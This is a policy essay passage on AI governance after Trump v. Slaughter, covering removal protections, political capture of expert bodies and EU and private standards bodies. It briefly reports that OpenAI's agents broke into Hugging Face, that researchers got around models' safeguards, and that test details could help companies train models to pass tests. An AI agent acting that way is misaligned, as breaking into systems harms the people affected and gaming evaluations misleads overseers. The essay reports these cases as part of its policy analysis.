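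In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the justices had avoided this conclusion by treating the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. The Supreme Court now held that later cases had left almost nothing of that decision in force, and overruled whatever remained. It did not define the outer limits of executive power, and it left open whether Congress may still protect from removal the members of bodies that only investigate and inform, the judges of specialist tribunals such as the Tax Court, and the governors of the Federal Reserve.

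The Supreme Court took up the Federal Reserve the same morning. In August 2025, the director of another federal agency publicly accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of mortgage fraud. Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!" and, five days after the accusation, announced he had fired her. The allegations concerned her conduct before she took office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices kept her in her job while the lawsuit continues. Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities.

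*Cook* shows how courts can make removal protection effective. The government argued that the president alone decides what counts as "cause". The majority held that courts can review his decision, that cause must meet a "substantial threshold", and that it depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Otherwise a president could use any past misstep as a pretext, and governors would know this when they voted. The president must also explain the evidence, offer a way to respond and set a deadline, and Trump had done none of these. The justices didn't decide whether Cook had committed fraud, and Trump may try again to remove her. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) stressed that presidents can still dismiss governors if they establish cause more carefully.

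The majority distinguished the Federal Reserve on historical grounds. The first Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 and kept it outside the president's control, because the founders feared political manipulation of money. Sotomayor, who agreed with the result in *Cook*, asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why that principle should stop at monetary policy. The question is fair, because a president facing an election has short-term reasons to interfere with safety decisions as well as interest rates. But the exception rests on history as well as function, and an AI regulator has no eighteenth-century precedent.

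### Answering to voters

The majority's argument in *Slaughter* is about democracy as well as constitutional text, and it deserves serious attention even from people who dislike the result. An AI regulator could forbid a product that millions of people want, or allow one that might kill them. Voters who think it has chosen badly need some way to change course. If the president can dismiss the regulator's leaders, voters know whom to blame and can vote against him or his party at the next election. If he can't, he can say the decision wasn't his and the commissioners can say they merely applied the law, so nobody loses office.

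Agencies that are independent of the president also remain subject to politics. The Supreme Court warned that this independence often makes an agency more dependent on Congress. Jamison reports that some members of Congress tell agency leaders, "You belong to us." A legislator with a large data centre in her district might have more influence over an independent AI commissioner than over an official with a president's backing.

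An entrenched floor strengthens the argument. If a majority of voters can neither repeal the floor nor remove the people who interpret it, a few appointees could govern an important part of economic life for years against that majority's wishes.

Sotomayor replied that accountability is one value among several, and that the Constitution also allows for stability and impartial administration. She noted that even before the ruling, presidents named the FTC's chair, influenced its budget and could dismiss commissioners who neglected their duties. Its priorities clearly changed between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations. This is a good answer to the charge that the FTC was out of control, but it weakens the third premise, because insulation has not kept an agency's judgement very steady if its priorities change with each president.

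A supporter of safety floors can also reply that a floor is meant to limit what the next government can do, and an interpreter who leaves with the old government defeats that purpose. A defender of *Slaughter* could answer that the legislature should write the limit clearly into the law, as California did with its casualty threshold, instead of leaving it to officials. In practice, no legislature can do that for every danger, so someone will still have to exercise some discretion.

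Gorsuch joined the majority but worried that presidents now control that discretion. Congress had given commissions broad powers on the assumption that presidents would not control them. Congress may now need two-thirds of both houses to take back powers it granted by a simple majority, because a president can veto the attempt. A vague AI safety statute would carry the same danger. A president who wanted commissioners to read "unsafe" as "politically biased" could replace any who refused to do so.

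The democratic argument is strongest for one part of a safety determination, *t*, because voters have as good a claim as anyone to decide how much danger they will live with. It is much weaker for *p* and *s*. Voters gain little when a president can fire the scientist who reports that a model helped novices make a weapon, and they may lose the information they need to hold the president responsible.

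Caputo describes the conflict more generally as a "capability-accountability trap". To govern a new technology, a government must become better at processing information and acting on it. That makes its work more complex and therefore harder for courts, legislators and the public to oversee. He calls the quality that is lost scrutability, which includes being able to follow the reasons for a decision and tell who made it. Lawmakers and judges have tried to restore it by making agencies keep records and give reasons, but these duties have piled up until they hide as much as they reveal. A recent change to one number in the air-quality standard for fine particles took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and came with a 200-page preamble.

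Caputo reads *Slaughter* as one of a series of rulings, including the 2024 decision that ended judicial deference to agencies' legal interpretations, in which the justices moved power to people whom the public can identify. He thinks the justices were right about the problem but chose a remedy that weakens expert government just as pandemics and advanced AI make it more necessary. He would rather use AI to make complex decisions easier to inspect. Agencies would keep a file on the purpose, testing and versions of each AI system they use, and certain changes to a system would require a new public process. Judges would defer to agencies that had properly audited their tools.

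This could help outsiders check an estimate of *p*. It would help less with evidence that the government keeps secret, which may be the most important evidence in AI safety. It is also circular to oversee an AI regulator with systems that the regulated companies built. And people may understand why an agency chose one level of risk but still want another.

### What an AI regulator could still have

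The Commerce Department's AI testing centre loses little from *Slaughter*, because it already sat inside a department that the president controls. The ruling matters more for the commission that Congress might otherwise have created. If that body made and enforced rules, its insulation would now look like this:

| Feature | Position after *Slaughter* |
|---|---|
| For-cause removal of its heads | Lost. The president can dismiss them for any reason. |
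| Fixed, staggered terms | Congress can still set them, but they only cap how long someone serves. |
| Party-balance rule | The justices did not strike it down, but a president can fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty. |
| Senate confirmation | Survives. It affects who joins the agency, not who stays. |
| Protected funding | Survives, though removable officials decide how to use the money. |
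| Job protection for career staff | Survives in part, with an uncertain future. |

The last row may matter most, given what Feinstein and Wood found about civil servants. A 2026 rule made tens of thousands more federal positions eligible for dismissal at will. Sotomayor also warned that the majority's logic has no obvious limit that would exclude the civil service, because junior officials exercise executive power too.

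Congress could try to house AI safety in the Federal Reserve, but the Supreme Court seems to have anticipated the idea. In a footnote in *Cook*, the Court withheld approval from any new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy. A body that tests models and reports to Congress has better prospects. In *Slaughter*, Roberts wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies to help with its own functions, and he distinguished investigating and informing from the power to enforce. Members of such a body could estimate *p* and *s* with real job security, but they could not block a model or fine a company. It is unclear how much investigative power they could have, such as a right to demand access to unreleased models.

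State governments have more freedom to protect agency members from removal. *Slaughter* rests on Article II of the US Constitution, which concerns the president, not governors. Roberts described how, after independence, almost every state had a weak governor who could act only with a council's consent. California or New York could therefore give an AI safety board fixed terms and for-cause protection if its own constitution allowed it. Neither has done so, and New York's new AI office belongs to a department whose head the governor appoints. Even a board with these protections could lose its authority over AI safety if federal law preempted the state's.

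The ruling does not apply to regulators abroad. The EU's AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, although the European Commission, a political body, supervises the most powerful general-purpose models. Britain's Parliament could give the AI Security Institute a statutory board with protected members, but a later Parliament could abolish it by a simple majority.

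## How expert bodies become partisan

A party can gain control of an expert body's judgements even when the body is legally independent. Politicians can capture it from outside by dismissing its members, appointing sympathisers, changing whom it reports to or deciding what it may publish. A body can also drift from inside without anyone forcing it, when experts come to share one outlook through training, hiring and friendship and stop noticing that it affects their answers. Politicians who capture a body usually justify doing so by accusing the experts of having already drifted.

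Some general evidence suggests that outside control makes agencies perform worse. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), David Lewis compared federal programmes graded by George W. Bush's budget office and found that those under political appointees scored lower than those under career managers. But the grades measured management, not whether anyone judged a danger correctly. The best evidence about judgements of danger comes from individual cases. The three here are all from the second Trump administration, so they are a weak guide to how other governments behave.

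### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has recommended vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) since 1964. Insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends once the CDC's director agrees. The health secretary chooses the members, and no law protects them from dismissal.

On June 9, 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the committee. He announced the first replacements two days later. Choosing a member had historically taken about two years, according to a court order included in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026). Kennedy accused the old committee of conflicts of interest. His department added that the Biden administration had appointed every member and that the Trump administration could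 not have chosen a majority until 2028, which is the kind of delay staggered terms are meant to create.

Within weeks, the new members voted to recommend flu vaccines only if they don't contain thimerosal, a preservative. In September they stopped recommending routine COVID vaccination and left the choice to patients and their doctors. In December they voted 8–3 for a similar change to hepatitis B vaccination for babies whose mothers test negative. The CDC adopted all three changes.

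The largest change came in January 2026, when the CDC's acting head cut the number of vaccines routinely recommended for children from seventeen to eleven after Trump asked for a comparison with other countries. He took advice from the heads of three other agencies but did not consult even Kennedy's own appointees on the committee.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On March 16, 2026, Judge Brian Murphy temporarily blocked the new schedule, the three votes and 13 of the committee's 15 appointments. Federal law requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" in the views they represent and the work they do. Murphy reviewed most of the members individually and found that, even on a generous reading, only six of the fifteen had meaningful experience with vaccines. The others included a psychiatrist and a transplant surgeon. In response to a question from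 Murphy, the government's lawyer said a court could not review a hypothetical CDC policy of encouraging people to catch measles.

Murphy's order stopped the changes, but it also left the committee with too few members to vote, so it can't recommend new vaccines or withdraw old ones. Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that the government accepted the rulings on the schedule and the votes and appealed only to get its appointees back. At the hearing on October 6, the appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, said it was hard to know what harm the block on appointments was meant to address. The Department of Justice also argues that the order encourages judges to vet advisers throughout the government. That worry is reasonable, because a judge who decides who counts as an expert takes over part of the expert body's job.

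Groups outside the federal government also resisted. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule in August 2025, and Kennedy warned that doctors who departed from the CDC's list would lose legal protection. Fourteen states and Pennsylvania's governor supported Murphy's order in the State of Arizona et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). All fourteen have Democratic attorneys general, and Biden appointed Murphy. A Republican who distrusted the old committee would have little reason to see Murphy or the states as neutral.

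### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, had much stronger protections on paper. They resemble the FTC's: five members, staggered terms, a limit on how many members can belong to one party, and removal only for cause.

In February 2025, Trump told independent agencies to send important draft rules to the White House for review. On May 23 he signed an order about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, complaining that it tried to shield Americans from "the most remote risks" and ignored the cost. He gave it at most eighteen months to decide on an application for a new reactor and told it to reconsider how it estimates the danger of radiation.

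The commission's rules assume that any extra dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer. Critics think doses below some threshold add no risk. The data can't easily settle this, because the extra cancers that the proportional assumption predicts at very low doses are too few to distinguish from the ordinary rate. The choice affects costs, because if no dose is safe, it makes sense to require operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already under the legal limit.

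Serious scientists disagree about the model, so a regulator could abandon it in good faith. But the commission had reviewed the model in 2021, after critics petitioned it, and had kept it. Trump ordered the commission to reconsider the model and, in the same passage of the order, called it flawed. Whether the model is sound is a question about *p*, the probability of harm in a safety determination, and he gave the experts his answer to it.

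Three weeks later Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the commission under Biden and whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said Trump had given no cause. A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". E&E News also reported, citing people who knew about the meeting, that an official from Trump's cost-cutting team had told the commission to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the energy or defence departments had already tested.

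The clearest early change was that reviews became faster. In December 2025 the commission's staff finished their safety evaluation of a new type of reactor in Wyoming months ahead of the original schedule. A quick review may be as careful as a slow one. The complaint that the commission was too cautious was also not partisan, since Congress had voted for faster licensing in 2024 with support from both parties. The firing of a Democratic commissioner without cause is stronger evidence that the method of changing the commission was partisan than that the results were.

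Radiation limits were harder to change because the commission has to propose a new rule, consider public comments and be ready to defend its reasons in court. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, didn't need a commission's agreement when he told his own department in January 2026 to drop the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle. Two Democratic commissioners also stayed on after Hanson left, though they told senators in September 2025 that they could lose their jobs too. *Trump v. Slaughter* has since removed most of their legal protection.

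### The US AI testing centre

The US AI testing centre never had such protections. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST, and it tested models that companies chose to share. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that earlier officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Outsiders can infer less from the second renaming, because Trump had just ordered a general move away from the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

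The centre's leadership was unstable between the two renamings. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, reports that a new director took over in April 2026 and lost the job within days, that his replacement resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST now runs the centre as well. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

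On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. An earlier draft had proposed a mandatory 90-day review, but the final version only invites companies to share models up to 30 days before release, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of this process. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, according to the text published by CNAS (2026), a think tank.

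A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. They described this as a pause while the government carried out the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

There are good national-security reasons for some secrecy. A public report that one model is unusually good at finding flaws in software would help criminals and foreign spies choose their tools, and details of the tests would help companies train models to pass them. The June order classified the testing of cyber abilities and let the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers and researchers.

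Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, accepted the security concerns but asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible. He pointed out in his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) that the centre's public reports on DeepSeek's models had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese AI. His request shows that objections to secrecy came from both parties. It also suggests a narrower measure, in which officials withhold the details of a dangerous ability but still publish a conclusion about the model.

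In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared the White House might soften the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the request.

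People outside the government can't read the centre's safety judgements, so they can't tell whether those judgements have changed. The government may have left every conclusion unchanged and withheld them for good reasons, or it may be quietly raising *t*, the level of risk it accepts. It has been just as secretive about its wider testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

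The centre's weak legal position also made these changes hard to stop. Its supporters could write letters, ask questions in Congress and sue for documents, but they had no protected official to defend, and no law required the centre to publish.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On June 12, three days after the *Wall Street Journal*'s report, the government showed it could block a model without a public judgement from any expert body. Lutnick wrote to the AI company Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. They were unavailable for 18 days, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

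The alarm had come from another company, Amazon. Its researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and its chief executive told the treasury secretary. It is unclear whether anyone independent checked the claim. Anthropic said Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) listed "susceptibility to outside interests" among the reasons to doubt the administration's ability to oversee AI.

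Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules that treat giving certain technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. It is unsettled whether the Act and these rules cover someone who only uses a model over the internet, because the software stays on American servers.

The act also limits who can review such an order. It exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which courts normally check whether an agency acted reasonably. A company can appeal within the Commerce Department, but the official who hears the appeal works for the secretary who issued the order. Courts can still consider claims that the department violated the Constitution or went beyond its legal powers altogether. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on the second ground. Public access to Fable 5 returned a week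 later.

The episode is hard to classify. An observer could suspect retaliation, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models and a senior defence official had publicly called its chief executive a liar. But a flaw in the safeguards of a very capable model could be a real danger, and if the government had good evidence of one, the order would count as honest updating. Rasser argues that the government needed a proper process in either case. He wants Congress to create a security review agency with safeguards against capture. Sceptics say politicians or industry would capture it, and he replies that the existing arrangement already let one company's unverified claim determine what happened to another's product.

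### Which signs came first

In all three cases, a politician announced a conclusion or acted without the experts before removing any of them. On May 27, 2025, Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. Thirteen days later, he dismissed the committee he should normally have consulted. Trump called the radiation model flawed three weeks before he fired Hanson. Lutnick accused those previously in charge of the testing centre of censorship ten months before its new director lost the job.

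The other signs came in no fixed order. White House review came early at the nuclear regulator, under a policy covering nearly all independent agencies, but the reported link between the testing centre's staff and the White House came late. Control of publication mattered most at the testing centre, where decisions were not made by vote. Where safety judgements visibly changed, as with vaccines, they did so after the personnel had changed.

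The first sign is likely to give many false alarms, because new governments constantly criticise the experts they inherit and often nothing follows. Something did follow in all three of these cases, so they can't show how often such criticism leads nowhere. A more specific warning is a government skipping the body's usual procedure without giving a reason. Kennedy named new members two days after dismissing the old ones, and this was visible long before anyone could judge the new committee's votes.

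### Experts who think alike

Kennedy, Trump and Lutnick each claimed to be correcting experts who had already lost their neutrality. This claim needs a separate test, because it could be true even if the remedy was worse than the problem.

Experts in and around the US government lean Democratic. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu, 2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. About half of the civil servants were Democrats, and they were most common in the senior ranks. The Republican share fell from roughly a third to about a quarter. Scientists lean further toward the Democrats. When the Pew Research Center surveyed members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2009, 55% called themselves Democrats and 6% Republicans.

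A party label doesn't show that someone's work is biased. Feinstein and Wood's finding that civil servants are mostly moderate is compatible with these figures, since a registered Democrat can hold views near the centre. But Spenkuch and his colleagues found that contracts ran further over budget, by about 8% of the average overrun, when the officials overseeing them faced a president from the other party. They attribute this mainly to lower morale. They also found that career staff did not leave in large numbers when the White House changed hands, so each president inherits many people who voted against him.

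A more direct test comes from George Borjas and Nate Breznau (2024), in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*. They studied an experiment in which 71 teams of researchers, who had first stated their own views on immigration policy, received the same data and were asked whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects than teams that opposed it, largely because the two sides chose different statistical models. If something similar happens in AI safety, two honest groups could test the same AI model and report different values of *p*.

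Not all the evidence points that way. Diego Reinero and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?*, rated nearly 200 published findings for political slant and found that liberal-leaning results held up in repeat studies about as well as conservative-leaning ones. Bias probably matters most where researchers can choose among many defensible methods and nobody repeats the work, as is often the case with estimates of catastrophic AI risk.

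Even unbiased experts are less useful if half the country distrusts them. The sociologist Gordon Gauchat (2012) found that American conservatives trusted science more than liberals or moderates did in 1974 and less than either by 2010. In a 2024 Pew survey, 88% of Democrats but only 66% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. Experts can add to this distrust themselves. Floyd Zhang (2023) showed some participants in an experiment that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Biden in 2020. Trump supporters who saw this trusted *Nature* much less and were less willing to read its advice on COVID. The endorsement barely changed participants' opinions of the candidates.

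Replacing the experts doesn't reliably restore trust either. Kennedy said he wanted to rebuild confidence in vaccines. Polls by KFF, a health research organisation, found that Democrats' trust in the CDC's vaccine information fell after his changes, and most Republicans still didn't trust it.

### The dispute over AI evaluators

In AI safety, critics complain about an outlook tied more to effective altruism than to any political party. Members of this movement try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them consider advanced AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. Donors linked to the movement have paid for much of the research on that threat. A critic could reasonably suspect people from this background of expecting catastrophe before they run a test.

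The testing centre faced this charge in its first months. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, because they feared his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Christiano later became the institute's head of AI safety.

The dispute returned in 2026 over METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism and to the companies they would oversee. One of the lead investigators is married to Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Another recent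 recruit came from Anthropic.

METR answers that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined its board only after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and that people who have worked in the labs are well suited to testing their models.

These replies deal fairly well with the suspicion that a company bought a result, but not with a shared outlook, which can bias an evaluator without any payment. The two accusations also predict opposite errors, since an evaluator too close to effective altruism would tend to exaggerate a danger and one too close to OpenAI would tend to play it down. An evaluator could have both ties, and the biases wouldn't necessarily cancel out.

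Hiring only evaluators with no ties would exclude many of the people who understand the models best. Borjas and Breznau's experiment suggests giving the same model to teams with different expectations and requiring each to publish its methods, so others can see where their answers differ. The government's testing centre could be one of those teams, but only if it can publish again.

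## Standards bodies and industry self-regulators

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, several American writers have looked outside the government for an interpreter of AI safety, because a president can fire the head of an agency but not the members of a private committee. An article in Lawfare argues that the decision rules out an independent AI commission and strengthens the case for private regulators. Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* recommends accredited private organisations that would test AI systems and leave every coercive decision to the government. It argues that these organisations would gradually build a shared account of the risks that no single administration could easily change.

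Since the 1980s, the European Union has relied on private committees to fill in the details of its product safety laws, and it chose the same method for much of the AI Act.

### How a standard gains legal force in the EU

The AI Act sets out requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, in general terms. A technical standard turns them into something an engineer can follow. It gains legal force in four steps:

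1. **Request.** The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for standards on particular subjects. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, for AI standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. **Drafting.** A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC writes the text. Its experts join through their national bodies, and their employers usually pay for their time. The national bodies invite public comments on the draft and then vote on it, with more weight for larger countries.
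3. **Publication.** The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
4. **Presumption of conformity.** From then on, authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets whichever legal requirements the standard covers.

Lawyers call the result a harmonised standard. Companies may ignore it and prove compliance another way, but few will want the extra expense and uncertainty. The incentive to follow the standards is stronger for some biometric systems, because a developer can assess its own system only if it applies the harmonised standards in full. Otherwise it must pay an outside body to do the assessment.

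The Commission keeps some control. It can refuse to publish a reference to a standard, or withdraw the reference after a member state or the European Parliament objects. If the committees fail to produce a standard, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which have the same legal effect.

The Commission wanted the AI standards by April 30, 2025, but the committees have been late. They put the first draft standard, on quality management, out for public consultation only at the end of that October. By then CEN and CENELEC had shortened their usual procedure and were aiming to finish in late 2026. Companies complained that they could not prepare for rules whose details did not exist. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the high-risk duties only once it had confirmed that standards and other help were available, or at a final deadline if that never happened. Under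 that plan, the speed of private committees would have partly determined when the duties took effect.

Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. The amended Act delays the duties for most high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The Act delays the remaining duties, which cover AI inside regulated products, to August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

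None of this yet covers the dangers that a safety floor is mainly meant to address. The 2023 request concerned high-risk systems, not the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of those models can rely on a separate code of practice until harmonised standards exist for them.

### Value choices in technical committees

The AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to reduce its risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". The legislature did not set the acceptable level, *t*, so a committee writing a risk-management standard must either set it or leave it to the developer.

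In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the real rule-making would probably happen in standardisation. CEN and CENELEC had plenty of experience with lifts and toys but little with fundamental rights, and their committees would have to decide questions such as which kinds of bias matter and how much to tolerate. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a harmonised standard. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part, but they rarely have the staff to follow years of technical meetings.

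How a standard defines risk can determine whose interests it protects. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre warned in 2024 that existing international AI standards deal mostly with risks to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act protects the health, safety and rights of other people. A company could therefore follow the international standards and still not assess the risks that the Act covers. The same problem could arise in California and New York, where large developers must describe how they incorporate international standards.

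One defence of the committees is that somebody has to write these details, and the European Parliament is no better equipped to choose a test for a medical image classifier. The Commission also told CEN and CENELEC to include civil society and experts on fundamental rights, but the membership still leans towards business. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that about 55% of the joint AI committee's 143 members in January 2025 worked for companies or consultancies. The process is also opaque. On November 27, 2026, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions as European Ombudsman, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

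The EU's Court of Justice has twice refused to treat harmonised standards as purely private. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) began with a youth centre in Dublin whose floors and walls cracked because the crushed rock under them had swollen. The builder sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the harmonised standard for such material. The Court of Justice held that it could, because the standard was part of EU law. A private body had written the standard, but the Commission had requested and supervised the work, and the standard's legal effects followed from its publication in the Official Journal.

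In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two nonprofits asked the European Commission for free copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety, which the standards bodies sold. The Commission refused, citing copyright. The Court of Justice ruled for the nonprofits, reasoning that people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

After these rulings, a court can overrule the committee that drafted an AI standard on what the standard means, including what its phrase "acceptable residual risk" covers. Judges are much less likely to replace a committee's number with one of their own, so the choice of *t* would usually stand. The right to a copy covers only the finished text, so it doesn't let an outsider find out why the committee picked one threshold over another or whose employee proposed it.

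### The accounting model

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks AI companies should follow the accounting profession's example. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) also starts from *Slaughter*. AI companies already have safety frameworks, review committees and outside testers, but they lack a written standard controlled by someone else, and auditors who check each company against it.

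Accounting bodies founded the International Accounting Standards Committee in London in 1973. According to Gadinis, it operated as a club for about 25 years. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, would not recognise its rules unless it reformed, so in 2001 a new board replaced it. Its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. The United States never adopted them, but its own Financial Accounting Standards Board has a similar design.

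Governments kept a narrow power over the international board. In 2009 a group of securities regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained what Gadinis describes as a veto over who sits on the board "and nothing else". Under the foundation's constitution, their power is slightly less direct than that, because they approve the trustees who appoint the board. Each government also decides whether to adopt the standards.

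That second power mattered more. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European banks wanted to stop marking down certain assets to their collapsing market prices. The European Commission threatened to drop part of the international standard from EU law. The board changed the standard within days, without its usual public consultation, and many banks reported smaller losses as a result. Its members had full-time contracts and didn't answer to any outside firm, but the board needed Europe to keep using its standards.

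The American board had a similar experience. In the early 1990s it planned to make companies count staff stock options as an expense. Technology companies objected strongly, and in 1994 the Senate condemned the plan by 88 votes to 9. The board retreated and did not impose the rule until 2004, after a series of accounting scandals. The industry had persuaded both parties, so swapping the parties to test whether a reading is fair would not have detected its influence.

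Accounting is an imperfect guide to AI for another reason. Companies gain something by submitting to a strict accounting standard, because investors pay less for shares in a company whose figures they distrust. AI companies have a weaker incentive to accept strict safety standards, because most of the people who would die in an engineered pandemic are not customers of the company whose model helped to cause it. An AI standards board would also have to write requirements for systems that change every few months, whereas the 1973 committee could build on several centuries of bookkeeping practice.

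### FINRA and who should pay

The other financial model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), has more government involvement. It is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Its members pay for it, and a firm generally can't deal with the public without joining. The SEC supervises FINRA, approves most of its rules after public comment and hears appeals from firms FINRA punishes.

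On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA. Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required to release a model in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. According to Gadinis, the body in the Treasury's version would report to a Treasury official, so a single political appointee would oversee it, whereas the SEC's commissioners oversee FINRA. The president can dismiss either the appointee or the commissioners, but the SEC must publish a proposed FINRA rule and consider comments before approving it, which leaves a public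 record.

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, the first two of whom held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency and NIST, examined these plans in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They accept that a body like FINRA could work, but their main worry is how it would be funded. Before the 2008 crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that later failed. FINRA tries to avoid this by giving its board more public members than industry ones, but critics fear that the public members may stop putting the public first as their own interests shift over the years.

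Their remedy is to split the work into three parts with separate structures and budgets:

- **Specification**, which means defining "safe" and "tested". Only money from outside the industry should pay for it.
- **Infrastructure**, meaning the shared tools for running tests. AI companies could fund these through an engineering body such as MLCommons.
- **Evaluation** of particular models.

The split roughly matches the structure of a safety determination. Whoever writes the specification chooses *t* and much of *H*, the set of harms that count, while the evaluator mostly estimates *p*, the probability of harm. If a biased evaluator gets one model wrong, a second evaluator may catch the mistake, but a biased specification affects every model because even honest evaluators will apply it.

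If Congress provides the neutral money, a hostile majority can cut it. If charities do, many of the obvious donors have ties to effective altruism, which critics already hold against evaluators such as METR. A compulsory fee on AI companies would be a reasonable compromise, because industry money is dangerous when a company can threaten to withhold it. Since 2002 the American accounting board has received most of its budget from a fee that listed companies must pay by law, so none of them can make that threat. A fee wouldn't satisfy Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy if they literally mean that no dollar generated by an AI company should influence the standards.

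Evaluators need protection as well. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that even METR receives computing credits from the AI companies it works with. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose that a federal clearinghouse accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and decide which auditor examines which company. Auditors would then have less reason to please the companies they examine, since those companies could not choose them again. But the clearinghouse would also set the minimum standards for auditors, and a president who controlled it could favour auditors whose conclusions suited the administration.

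### Who writes the standards under the White House Accord

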